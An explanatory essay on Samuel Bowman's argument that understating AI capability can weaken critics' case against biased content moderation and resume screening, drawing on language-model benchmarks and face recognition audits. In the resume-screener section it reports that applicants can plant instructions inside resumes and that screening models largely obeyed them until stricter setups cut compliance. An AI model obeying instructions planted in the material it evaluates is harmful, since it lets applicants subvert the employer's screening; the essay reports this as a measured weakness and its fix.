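# How understating AI's abilities can weaken the case against present-day harms such as biased content moderation and resume screening

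## The argument and the systems it concerns

Underclaiming means stating or implying that AI systems are less capable than they are. The term comes from Samuel Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), a paper addressed to researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The opposite is overclaiming, or hype. Many researchers had responded to hype by stressing what the systems got wrong, and Bowman thought some of them had gone too far. In Bowman's view, researchers who understate what AI can do may lose the credibility they need to push for fixes to present-day harms such as biased content moderation and biased resume screening.

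The argument runs in four steps.

1. A researcher says that a system cannot do something.
2. The operator (the platform, employer or agency that runs the system and sees its results) sees it do that thing.
3. The operator stops trusting the researcher.
4. The same researcher reports, accurately, that the system is hurting people, and the operator ignores the report.

Step one contains a capability claim, which says what a system can or cannot do, and step four contains a harm claim, which says that a system's use injures or disadvantages someone. Neither claim establishes the other. A spam filter can work badly and hurt nobody, and a surveillance tool can hurt people precisely because it works. In Bowman's argument, the two claims are linked only because the same person makes both, so an error in the first leads people to stop listening to the second.

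An operator also sees thousands of results and can compare them with what the job used to cost, while a rejected applicant, or someone whose post has disappeared, usually sees one decision and has nothing to compare it with. Bowman observes that models are "often both useful and harmful", especially when the harm falls on someone other than the operator.

The steps follow only if the capability claim is false as the operator understands it and the operator has looked closely enough to notice. Even then, steps three and four are predictions about how people behave. Bowman infers them from the operator's position and does not measure them, so they are a plausible hypothesis. Their plausibility depends partly on what these systems do and what their operators can observe.

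### What a moderation classifier does

A content moderation classifier predicts whether a post breaks a platform's rules, giving either a label or a probability. The platform then removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a human reviewer.

In the older design, people label thousands of posts as acceptable or not, and training adjusts the program until its labels match theirs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the program never receives the written policy, so it has to infer the rule from the examples, and someone has to retrain it when the platform changes the rule. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) add in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that such classifiers often miss sarcasm and coded insults, and commonly flag harmless posts that mention minority groups.

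The newer design uses a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that produces text in response to a written prompt. Here the policy goes into the prompt alongside the post, so a platform can change its rules by editing a document. A team at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sets out the mechanics in detail. In the example that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, give, the prompt holds instructions, the policy, the post and some facts about the account: its name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model returns its written-out reasoning, a label and a probability. The system then applies a cut-off, written τ:

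flag the post if P(violation | instructions, policy, content) ≥ τ

The operator picks τ by testing values on posts whose correct labels it already knows. With τ at 0.9, few acceptable posts come down but more harmful ones stay up. Lowering τ to 0.5 removes more harmful posts, but also more acceptable ones. The mix of mistakes therefore depends partly on the operator's choice and only partly on the model. The threshold gives the operator coarser control than the formula suggests. Liu and colleagues found that the probabilities bunched at the extremes, because the model's reasoning had usually settled the matter by the time it produced a label. They addressed this by sampling several lines of reasoning for the same post and combining the results.

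Language models are also slower and more expensive than older classifiers, which matters to a platform with billions of posts. OpenAI describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out content in a sensitive area, then running a reasoning model only on that content. It concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model working directly from the policy. Kath and colleagues describe a similar division of labor, with language models reserved for ambiguous posts. They find that language models are also used to label training data, summarize evidence for human reviewers, draft explanations for appeals, and check past decisions for bias.

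Platforms vary in how far they let these models act alone in 2026. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann and Turk (2026) wrote in July that independent deployment was not yet widespread because of cost, bias and weaker performance outside English. They also doubt that a written policy in a prompt can ever fully govern a model's behavior. Meta has gone further than most. According to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had already replaced half of the company's human review requests, and Meta expected them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta (2026) says people will keep a key role in the gravest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

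### What a resume screener does

A resume screener takes a job description and one or more resumes and produces output that an employer can use to decide which candidates advance. It usually works alongside an applicant tracking system, the software employers use to collect applications and move candidates from stage to stage.

*AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes one of the later resume scorers, which compare meanings instead of matching words as earlier ones did. Fixed rules extract the candidate's name, phone number and years of experience. A small language model converts each skill phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The program measures how similar the lists are and combines the results into a weighted score. A candidate who writes "people management" can then get credit for a job that asks for "team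 leadership".

A screener built on a large language model takes the whole resume as text, together with the job's requirements and the employer's screening rules. The form of the output depends on what the employer asks for. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested six forms, including a yes-or-no shortlist decision, a numerical score, a requirement-by-requirement rubric and a ranking of several candidates. They ran four models on 210 resumes across 14 jobs. Scores generally separated stronger qualifications from weaker ones better than yes-or-no decisions did. When a model compared two resumes side by side, their order changed which one it picked. Applicants can also plant instructions to the model inside a resume. Clearer permission rules, and a firmer separation of resume text from instructions, cut compliance with planted instructions from about 96% to below 6%. An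 employer therefore cannot judge a model apart from its setup, because the same model does better or worse depending on that setup.

Even where a recruiter makes the final decision, the screener affects which applications the recruiter looks at. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeat a figure that roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank candidates, but they qualify it with "allegedly" and note that business secrecy makes reliable statistics unavailable. They suspect that many organizations use general-purpose models without adapting them to hiring.

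The same paper separates two properties that arguments about hiring tools often conflate. The first is whether the tool picks the better candidate. To test this, Castleman and colleagues built pairs of resumes in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and some more, so the right answer was known in advance. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose correctly in 96% of the pairs. The second is how the tool handles equally qualified candidates who differ only in signs of race or sex. The right answer in that case is to express no preference, but the models did not reliably do so, and some selected one group more often than another. An employer who checks only the first property will have good reason to be impressed, but won't learn whether the tool favors one group over another.

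### Measuring errors and unequal treatment

An audit is a structured test of a system for errors or unequal treatment, run by its owner or by outsiders. In hiring, auditors mostly compare the rates at which groups advance. The callback gap is the difference between two groups' rates, in percentage points. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. *The Rules of the City of New York* requires audits of hiring tools to calculate the impact ratio, and gives an example of the underlying selection rate. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. If the most selected group has a rate of 50%, the callback gap is 10 points and the impact ratio is 0.8. With rates of 4% and 5%, the ratio would still be 0.8 but the gap would be only one point, so readers need to know which measure is being quoted. For tools that produce scores, the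 city replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

Neither figure accounts for qualifications. A gap among real applicants might come from the tool or from differences in who applied. To separate the two, researchers use paired-resume tests, in which they submit resumes that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership.

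For moderation, the central measure here is the false positive rate, the share of acceptable items that a system wrongly flags. Platforms tend to publish other measures, such as the "enforcement precision" in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which is the percentage of removals that were correct. Precision is calculated from the posts that were removed, while the false positive rate is calculated from the posts that should have stayed up. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so eight or nine removals in every hundred were mistakes. The mistakes look tiny as a share of all content on the two platforms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter.

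These are averages over a whole platform, so they can hide differences between groups of users. In November 2026 Meta said that its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers while finding 10% more violations. Some of its employees had meanwhile told the Guardian that the systems were taking down posts they should not, particularly in languages other than English, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both accounts could be accurate, because the total number of mistakes can fall while one group of users gets more of them.

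### A tool that is useful and unfair at once

In an invented example, a platform receives 10,000 posts, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. In each group, 10% of the posts are harmful. The platform's tool removes every post it flags. It flags 90% of the harmful posts in each group, but it also wrongly flags 3% of A's acceptable posts and 9% of B's.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
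| Posts | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful posts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmful posts removed | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Harmful posts missed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 7,200 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Acceptable posts removed | 216 | 162 | 378 |
| False positive rate | 3% | 9% | 4.2% |

The tool misses 100 harmful posts and removes 378 acceptable ones, a total of 478 errors, so it is right about 95% of the time. Without the tool, 1,000 harmful posts would stay up instead of 100. An operator who checks for fairness by comparing the share of harmful posts caught in each group will find that it is exactly 90% in both.

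The tool removes acceptable posts by group B three times as often as acceptable posts by group A. Of the 342 group B posts it removes, 162 are acceptable, or nearly half, compared with 216 of 936 for group A, or under a quarter. The 95% figure doesn't reflect this difference, partly because group B wrote only a fifth of the posts.

Suppose a critic now tells the operator that the tool does not work, or that it cannot tell harmful speech from harmless speech. The operator has 900 correct removals on file, so they see the claim as false and hear whatever the critic says next about group B as coming from someone who got the main point wrong. The critic may well have started from B's wrongful removals, which are real, but loses the operator's trust by turning them into a claim about the tool's general ability.

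The criticism "You remove 9% of group B's acceptable posts and 3% of group A's" is harder to dismiss because it is consistent with everything the operator has seen and describes a fault that someone could fix. If the platform lowered group B's rate to 3% and changed nothing else, it would make 108 fewer mistakes, and its accuracy would rise from about 95% to about 96%.

Even then, the operator might not be persuaded, because a gain of one percentage point is small and it may not care much about a fifth of its users. If the fix is to require a higher probability of harm before removing B's posts, the platform will probably also miss more of the harmful ones. But an operator who doubts the figure can check it without trusting the critic, by drawing 300 acceptable posts at random from each group. If the figure is right, the tool should have flagged about 9 of A's and 27 of B's.

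## 2017 to 2021: narrow failures reported as general limits

The critic in the invented example went from a real fault to a false claim about what the tool could do. Bowman thought that researchers in natural language processing had been doing the same in print, and gave four cases. In most of them the original result was sound, but later papers repeated it without saying which model had failed, how old it was, or what kind of test it had failed on.

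### A 2017 failure cited as a current one

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains about 108,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of text in the paragraph. Researchers score models on it with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. By 2017 the best system scored 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people. Jia and Liang suspected that such systems were mostly matching keywords. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), they tested this by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph.

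The paper's main method, AddSent, starts with a program that swaps key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then picks a fake answer, such as "Central Park", and combines the two into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers fix the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the true answer. The remaining sentences look a lot like the question but don't answer it. If there are several, AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A gentler method, AddOneSent, picks one at random.

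Across 16 published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. The human score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 under AddOneSent. Jia and Liang also tested four of the models on gibberish that a search program had assembled word by word to lower scores as much as possible, and those models' average fell to 6.7.

These models all came before modern pretraining, in which developers first train a model to predict words across a large body of text and then adapt it to a particular task. Google's BERT (2018) and the later XLNet (2019) both use this method. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) tested both on Jia and Liang's altered questions. Bowman compared their results with those of ReasoNet, which did best on the original questions among the 16 models Jia and Liang tested.

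| F1 score on | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

The BERT and XLNet figures are averages over ten training runs that differed by only about a point, so luck can't explain the improvement. Comparing them with ReasoNet slightly exaggerates the gain, because another 2017 model, Mnemonic Reader, did better, scoring 47 and 56 on the two altered sets. XLNet-Base still made over 40% fewer errors than Mnemonic Reader.

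The weakness remained, though. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) lists a stronger XLNet entry that scored 95.1 on ordinary SQuAD questions and 83.5 on AddOneSent, a loss of nearly 12 points, compared with the about three points people had lost.

Bowman's main example of a misleading citation is in an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, which cites Jia and Liang for the claim that when "current deep learning systems" are given material unlike their training data, "their behavior is unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". Bowman found similar statements in other highly cited papers. Linzen's sentence isn't plainly false, since even the stronger XLNet's performance dropped far more than people's did. But its evidence came from models that made about twice as many errors as those available in 2020, and that evidence gave no reason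 to think the fault was built into neural networks.

Zhou and colleagues found another reason to be careful with negative results from this period. They trained the same models ten times, changing only the random starting point. Scores on the standard tests barely changed, but on a test of reasoning about numbers the best and worst runs were about ten points apart. Many of the questions on that test were so alike that a model tended to get them right or wrong together. A researcher who trained a model once and got a bad score could easily have mistaken an unlucky run for a general weakness.

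### Tests that lag behind the models

Even careful research on a model's weaknesses usually appears well after the model. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major conference in the field. None tested a model newer than summer 2019, and five tested only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. In a similar check of another conference in late 2021, the gap was two years.

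Bowman grants that the delay has decent reasons. Good analysis is slow, and researchers who want to reproduce an earlier effect need to use the earlier model. But the delay distorts any literature review, because the review will compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of older ones.

The Winograd Schema Challenge shows how large the difference could be. It tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it and common sense is needed. With few training examples, BERT scored slightly below chance. DeBERTa, a later model similar enough that researchers could generally reuse their BERT methods on it, scored 96%.

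That score doesn't prove that DeBERTa had common sense. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 essay on whether models can learn meaning from text, describes a 2015 panel where someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the challenge's proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. "Then the WSC is not the test we thought it was," Morgenstern replied. Researchers later found flaws that made the test easier than its designers had intended. Still, anyone who used BERT's score to describe the models of 2021 would have been badly wrong about how well they did on that test.

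Ten papers is a small sample, but much larger samples have since shown the same lag in other fields. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, many of them in medicine, law, education and coding. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The median paper's strongest model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a major version apart, differ by about eight points.

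The direction of that result is better supported than its size. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 usable papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Of the full papers on models that can reason step by step before answering, only 21% reported whether that feature was on.

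None of this shows that the literature as a whole understates AI. Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the best than papers with positive ones, and the result did not pass their test. They also did not rerun old studies on newer models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. They note that a conclusion can still be true even if the model tested was far behind the best.

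Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that lean toward health research and found that the median age of the newest model in a paper rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. By 2026, 97% of the papers came out after the developer had released a successor to that model. Slow journals explain only part of this. Among journal articles whose newest model had been superseded by publication, and for which Gabashvili could find a submission date, 81% tested a model that was already superseded when the journal received them. Faster peer review therefore wouldn't fix most of the problem, and authors would still need to say which model they tested and avoid generalizing from it.

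### Whether a model can learn meaning from text

Another of Bowman's cases is the theoretical argument by Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They were responding to hype, and they had good examples of it. BERT's own developers had written of training "a model that understands sentence relationships".

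By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pairs (e, i) in which someone can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. The intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A language model, in Bender and Koller's sense, is trained only to predict text. Its training data contains expressions but no intents, so it can't learn from training which expressions go with which intents.

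"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns to predict their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

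Bowman finds the argument convincing under this definition and some others, though not under every definition that researchers use. But the argument predicts little about performance. A translation program could learn a detailed internal model of the world from text alone, use it to interpret each sentence and translate very well, yet still have no access to meaning in this sense. Bender and Koller similarly accept that if programs trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as ordinary translation programs, accurate translation wouldn't require understanding.

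They also exclude systems that learn from more than plain text, such as reading comprehension questions with marked answers or text paired with images. Bowman adds models that developers have adapted to produce labels to the exclusions. The argument therefore has little bearing on the older kind of moderation classifier, which learns from labeled posts.

Later papers were less careful about these limits. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) cited Bender and Koller as showing that a model can't learn meaning from form alone, then proposed a training technique that still used only form. A reader could easily conclude that Bender and Koller had identified a defect that better engineering might fix.

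Bowman also criticizes Utama and colleagues (2020), who cited Bender and Koller's paper for the finding that language models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in the data. That criticism seems too harsh, because the paper does review other researchers' experiments that found this. In one, BERT's score on an argument-reasoning test fell to chance once researchers added altered examples that removed the telltale words. Utama and colleagues could, however, have cited those experiments directly.

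Bender and Koller did make some predictions about performance, and one of them failed quickly. In an appendis, they asked GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, to complete "Three plus five equals", and got seven on one attempt and six on another. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only by predicting text. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the blogger Gwern Branwen soon tried several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3, OpenAI's next model. It got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear.

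In the online discussion at the conference, Bender replied that the story was there "to show what is missing" from what the octopus, and a language model, gets to learn from, and that whether the octopus could fool anyone wasn't really the point. Koller still predicted, more loosely, that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a system that had learned only from form. The essay partly supports them, noting that Branwen had to word the bear prompt carefully and that repeating standard safety advice is very different from inventing a weapon in an emergency.

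This is a fair defense of the octopus, which was a thought experiment. It works less well for the arithmetic, where the paper named a simple task and said that no pure language model could do it. GPT-2's wrong answers were weak evidence for that claim because, as the essay points out, GPT-2 had learned to continue web text plausibly, and a wrong sum can be a plausible continuation. Koller's version is safer because it only requires the system to fail some test at some point, but that also makes it very hard to disprove and of little use to someone deciding whether a system can do a particular job.

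### Test sets made of a model's mistakes

By about 2020 many standard tests had become too easy. Bowman and Dahl (2021) wrote in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that unreliable and biased systems were scoring so highly that the tests left little room to show improvement. One popular response was the adversarial test set, a collection of questions chosen because a particular model, or a similar one, gets them wrong. Typically a crowdworker writes questions while a model answers them live, and the test includes those it answers incorrectly.

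Such a test is certain to be hard for that model, however good the model is. Suppose model A answers 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly, an accuracy of 95%, and someone builds a test from the 500 it got wrong. A scores 0% on that test. If A had been 99% accurate, the test would contain 100 questions and A would still score 0%.

Other models' scores on the 500 questions depend heavily on how much their mistakes overlap with A's. Suppose model B is also 95% accurate and shares 400 of A's mistakes, while model C is 90% accurate but its mistakes are spread evenly across all the questions.

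| Model | Accuracy on all 10,000 | Wrong among A's 500 mistakes | Score on the adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 500 | 0% |
| B | 95% | 400 | 20% |
| C | 90% | 50 | 90% |

C is the worst of the three and gets by far the best score. In general, a model's score on the set is

1 − P(the model is wrong | A is wrong)

For A itself that probability is 1, so the score is always zero.

Human F1 scores also fell in Jia and Liang's study. They dropped by 13.1 points under AddSent, which kept the worst result from up to five versions of each question, but by only 3.4 under AddOneSent, which used one version at random. Much of the larger drop came from ordinary slips, because five attempts give people more chances to make one. Bowman gives an extreme example of this kind of selection. Many questions about language have debatable answers, so a test could consist entirely of cases where one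 careful person disagrees with the majority, and that person would score 0%.

In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman still recommended adversarial collection for gathering training data and for studying how models behave. A set of failures shows that they exist and may show what they have in common, but it can't show how often they happen in ordinary use, because whoever built the test left out the successes.

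Some papers drew that sort of conclusion anyway. Talmor and colleagues (2020) claimed that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences", citing results from an adversarial test set. Those results could show that models mishandle negation in some sentences, but not that they ignore it in general. The reporting rule Bowman proposed would have required Talmor and colleagues to mention that the test was designed to trick a model.

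The best-known paper on Bowman's list is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Much of it is about harm, including the energy large models use and the prejudices they pick up from web text. Its title also implies a limit on what the models can do, since a stochastic parrot strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. Critics have since used the phrase far more widely.

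Bowman objects to part of the evidence for that claim. The paper cites results on filtered test data to argue that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems built on language models. The filtering method, AFLite, uses a group of weak models to decide which questions to keep. This filtering doesn't force a strong model's score to zero, but Bowman points out that it can distort scores by any amount, for reasons unrelated to the skill the test is supposed to measure.

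If the claim uses "understanding" in Bender and Koller's sense, it rests on their argument about training data and doesn't need test scores. If it means that the systems can't do tasks that seem to require understanding, scores from a filtered test are poor support for it. An operator will probably read it the second way. The paper's points about energy use and prejudice rest on separate evidence.

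## 2018 to 2020: face recognition audits and the attacks on them

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the parrots paper, had earlier worked on an audit of software that analyzes faces. The audit led to a public argument between outside researchers and Amazon, and a US government agency later investigated much the same question using millions of photos. Face analysis is therefore the best documented case from this period of how an outside audit gains influence and which parts of it the audited company attacks. Operators of moderation and hiring tools mostly keep their results private, so outsiders can seldom check who is right in a dispute.

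### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well three commercial programs could tell from a photo whether a person was a man or a woman. The programs were made by Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells Face++. Existing photo collections were poorly suited to comparing groups because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, with the three lightest types counted as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

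| Error rate, April–May 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

A customer who looked only at the top row would see that the programs were right about nine times in ten. Darker-skinned women were in 21% of the photos but accounted for at least 61% of each program's mistakes.

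To check whether poorer photo quality in the African portraits explained the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, because its portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and covered the widest range of skin types. On those photos, Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 24% of darker-skinned women.

Gender Shades cautioned that darker skin might not be the direct cause of the higher error rates, because it could go together with face shapes or styles of dress that the training photos lacked. The paper also left it to later work to test whether the same gaps appear when software identifies people.

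### Testing the companies again

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before the results became public. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months. Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test on the new versions in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

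Microsoft's error rate for darker women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to about 4%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17%. The two newly audited companies, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker women and made no mistakes on lighter men. Their results were similar to those of the other three a year earlier, which fits the idea that public naming had pushed those three to improve.

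The comparison can't prove that, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they might have been improving too. Around the time the first audit came out, an IBM researcher also told MIT News that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model wasn't "specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper. But IBM did test the model against questions she had raised, and it stayed on friendly terms with the auditors. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) reports that the exchange influenced a new IBM collection of a million face images.

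### The ACLU test and the 80% threshold

Face recognition software compares two photos and scores how similar the faces are, and whoever runs it can set the threshold for a match. Guessing someone's sex from a photo is a different task, a form of face analysis. Amazon's Rekognition service offered both, and Amazon marketed it to police.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 publicly available arrest photos. Snow (2018) described the test, which cost $12.33, in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. People of color made up about 20% of Congress and nearly 40% of the 28 false matches. By those figures, Rekognition falsely matched roughly one in ten members of color and one in 25 of the others.

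The ACLU had left the threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. In Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), an Amazon spokesperson says that setting is fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that the company advises police to use 95% or more. Matt Wood, an Amazon manager, gave a different figure in a post reprinted as *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018). Amazon also reran the test on a larger set of photos at the higher setting and reported no misidentifications.

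This was fair as a technical point, but it answers the ACLU only if police use the higher threshold. POGO's *About-Face*, a timeline by a government watchdog group, notes that an earlier Amazon post about police work had used 85% in its example. According to Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined*, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, the only police customer that Amazon had acknowledged, said it didn't use a threshold. Its system showed investigators the five closest faces, however low the scores. Amazon had helped design that arrangement and defended it by saying that people reviewed every lead.

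The sheriff's office had a practical reason to avoid a strict cut-off. One of its slides showed a correct identification that scored 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have discarded.

Neither the ACLU's test nor Amazon's rerun matched the way this customer worked. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, explain that a search without a threshold always returns candidates, so a search for someone who isn't in the database returns only the wrong people. Differences between groups in the software's false positive rate then stop mattering, and the outcome depends on whether the person reading the list can reject the wrong faces. Grother and colleagues cite research showing that people are often bad at this.

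### Amazon's objections to the second audit

Amazon objected again in January 2019, after Raji and Buolamwini published their results. Wood called the paper misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, published by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Buolamwini replied point by point, as reported in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. In a letter, 26 researchers also defended the audit. The signers included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at AWS, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

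| Point in dispute | Amazon's objection | Answer from the auditors and their defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The test took place in August 2018, before a major update in November. | Some customers keep using older versions. |
| Threshold | The paper doesn't give the confidence level used, and results improve at the recommended one. | Users often keep the default settings, and software can be confident and wrong. |
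| Test data | Amazon found no significant difference between six ethnic groups in its own test of 12,000 photos. | Outsiders know too little about those photos to check, and ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type. |
| Metric | A single accuracy figure means little without knowing how a customer uses the prediction. | A single figure also hides differences between groups, so the audits gave each group's error rate. |
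| Task | Guessing a person's sex says nothing about how well the software recognizes faces. | The two technologies are related, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other. |

Amazon was right about the version. Anyone who quoted the August result to describe the software on sale in 2019 made the mistake that Bowman later found in language research. But an auditor can only test what is on sale at the time. The update gave Amazon a reason to ask for a new test, but it didn't make the old result wrong.

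The argument about confidence levels had already come up with IBM. When IBM repeated the Gender Shades test, it got an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, while Raji and Buolamwini got 16.97%. IBM counted only predictions with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every prediction. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites the two figures as evidence that the audits exaggerated the problem.

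A lower error rate at a 99% confidence cut-off is weaker evidence than it looks. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 100% for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 75% for darker-skinned women. The cut-off would therefore have thrown out more of the darker-skinned women's photos, and the error rate would have fallen partly because the hard cases were excluded. A fair comparison needs to show, for each group, how often the program gives an answer and how often that answer is wrong.

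Amazon damaged its own case when it later claimed that the ACLU and the MIT researchers had refused to release their data and test settings. POGO calls this false, since the method behind the MIT study had been public for about a year. The researchers add in their letter that the photos were available under license, and that companies unable to accept the license had got comparable results by following the paper's instructions.

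Amazon's best objection was about the task. MIT News had written that the same biases "probably" affected the programs' performance on other tasks, and MIT Technology Review reported that Rekognition "misidentifies" women and people with darker skin, although the audit had not asked it to identify anyone. Amazon could also quote the follow-up paper's stated aim of exposing weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". ITIF complained that Senator Ed Markey had used the results to warn about police use. (Markey was one of the 28 members whom Rekognition had falsely matched in the ACLU test, which did involve recognition.)

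Buolamwini replied that police could use a guess at someone's sex to narrow a search, and that a program that fails to detect darker faces will cause problems in either task. Both are good reasons to test recognition for the same gaps, but neither shows how large those gaps are. As with the language models, people had applied a sound result beyond the task it came from.

### NIST tests recognition directly

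The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the missing test in December 2019. Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US arrests, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

In face matching, a false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In good-quality application photos, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. False positives were two to five times as common for women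 as for men.

In US arrest photos, Black people had more false positives than white people but the lowest false negative rate of any group. Whether face recognition was less accurate on Black faces in these photos therefore depended on which kind of mistake was counted. A false positive at a locked door lets in a stranger, while one in a search for a suspect can lead police to an innocent person. Grother and colleagues complained that academic papers and news stories often discussed accuracy without specifying the kind of mistake.

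They also agreed with Amazon about which task had been tested, writing that the two gender studies "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms", although people had widely cited the studies against such algorithms. They recommended that anyone reporting bias state the class of algorithm tested, the threshold, which group had more errors, what kind of errors they were, and what happens when one occurs. Bowman later proposed a similar rule for language research.

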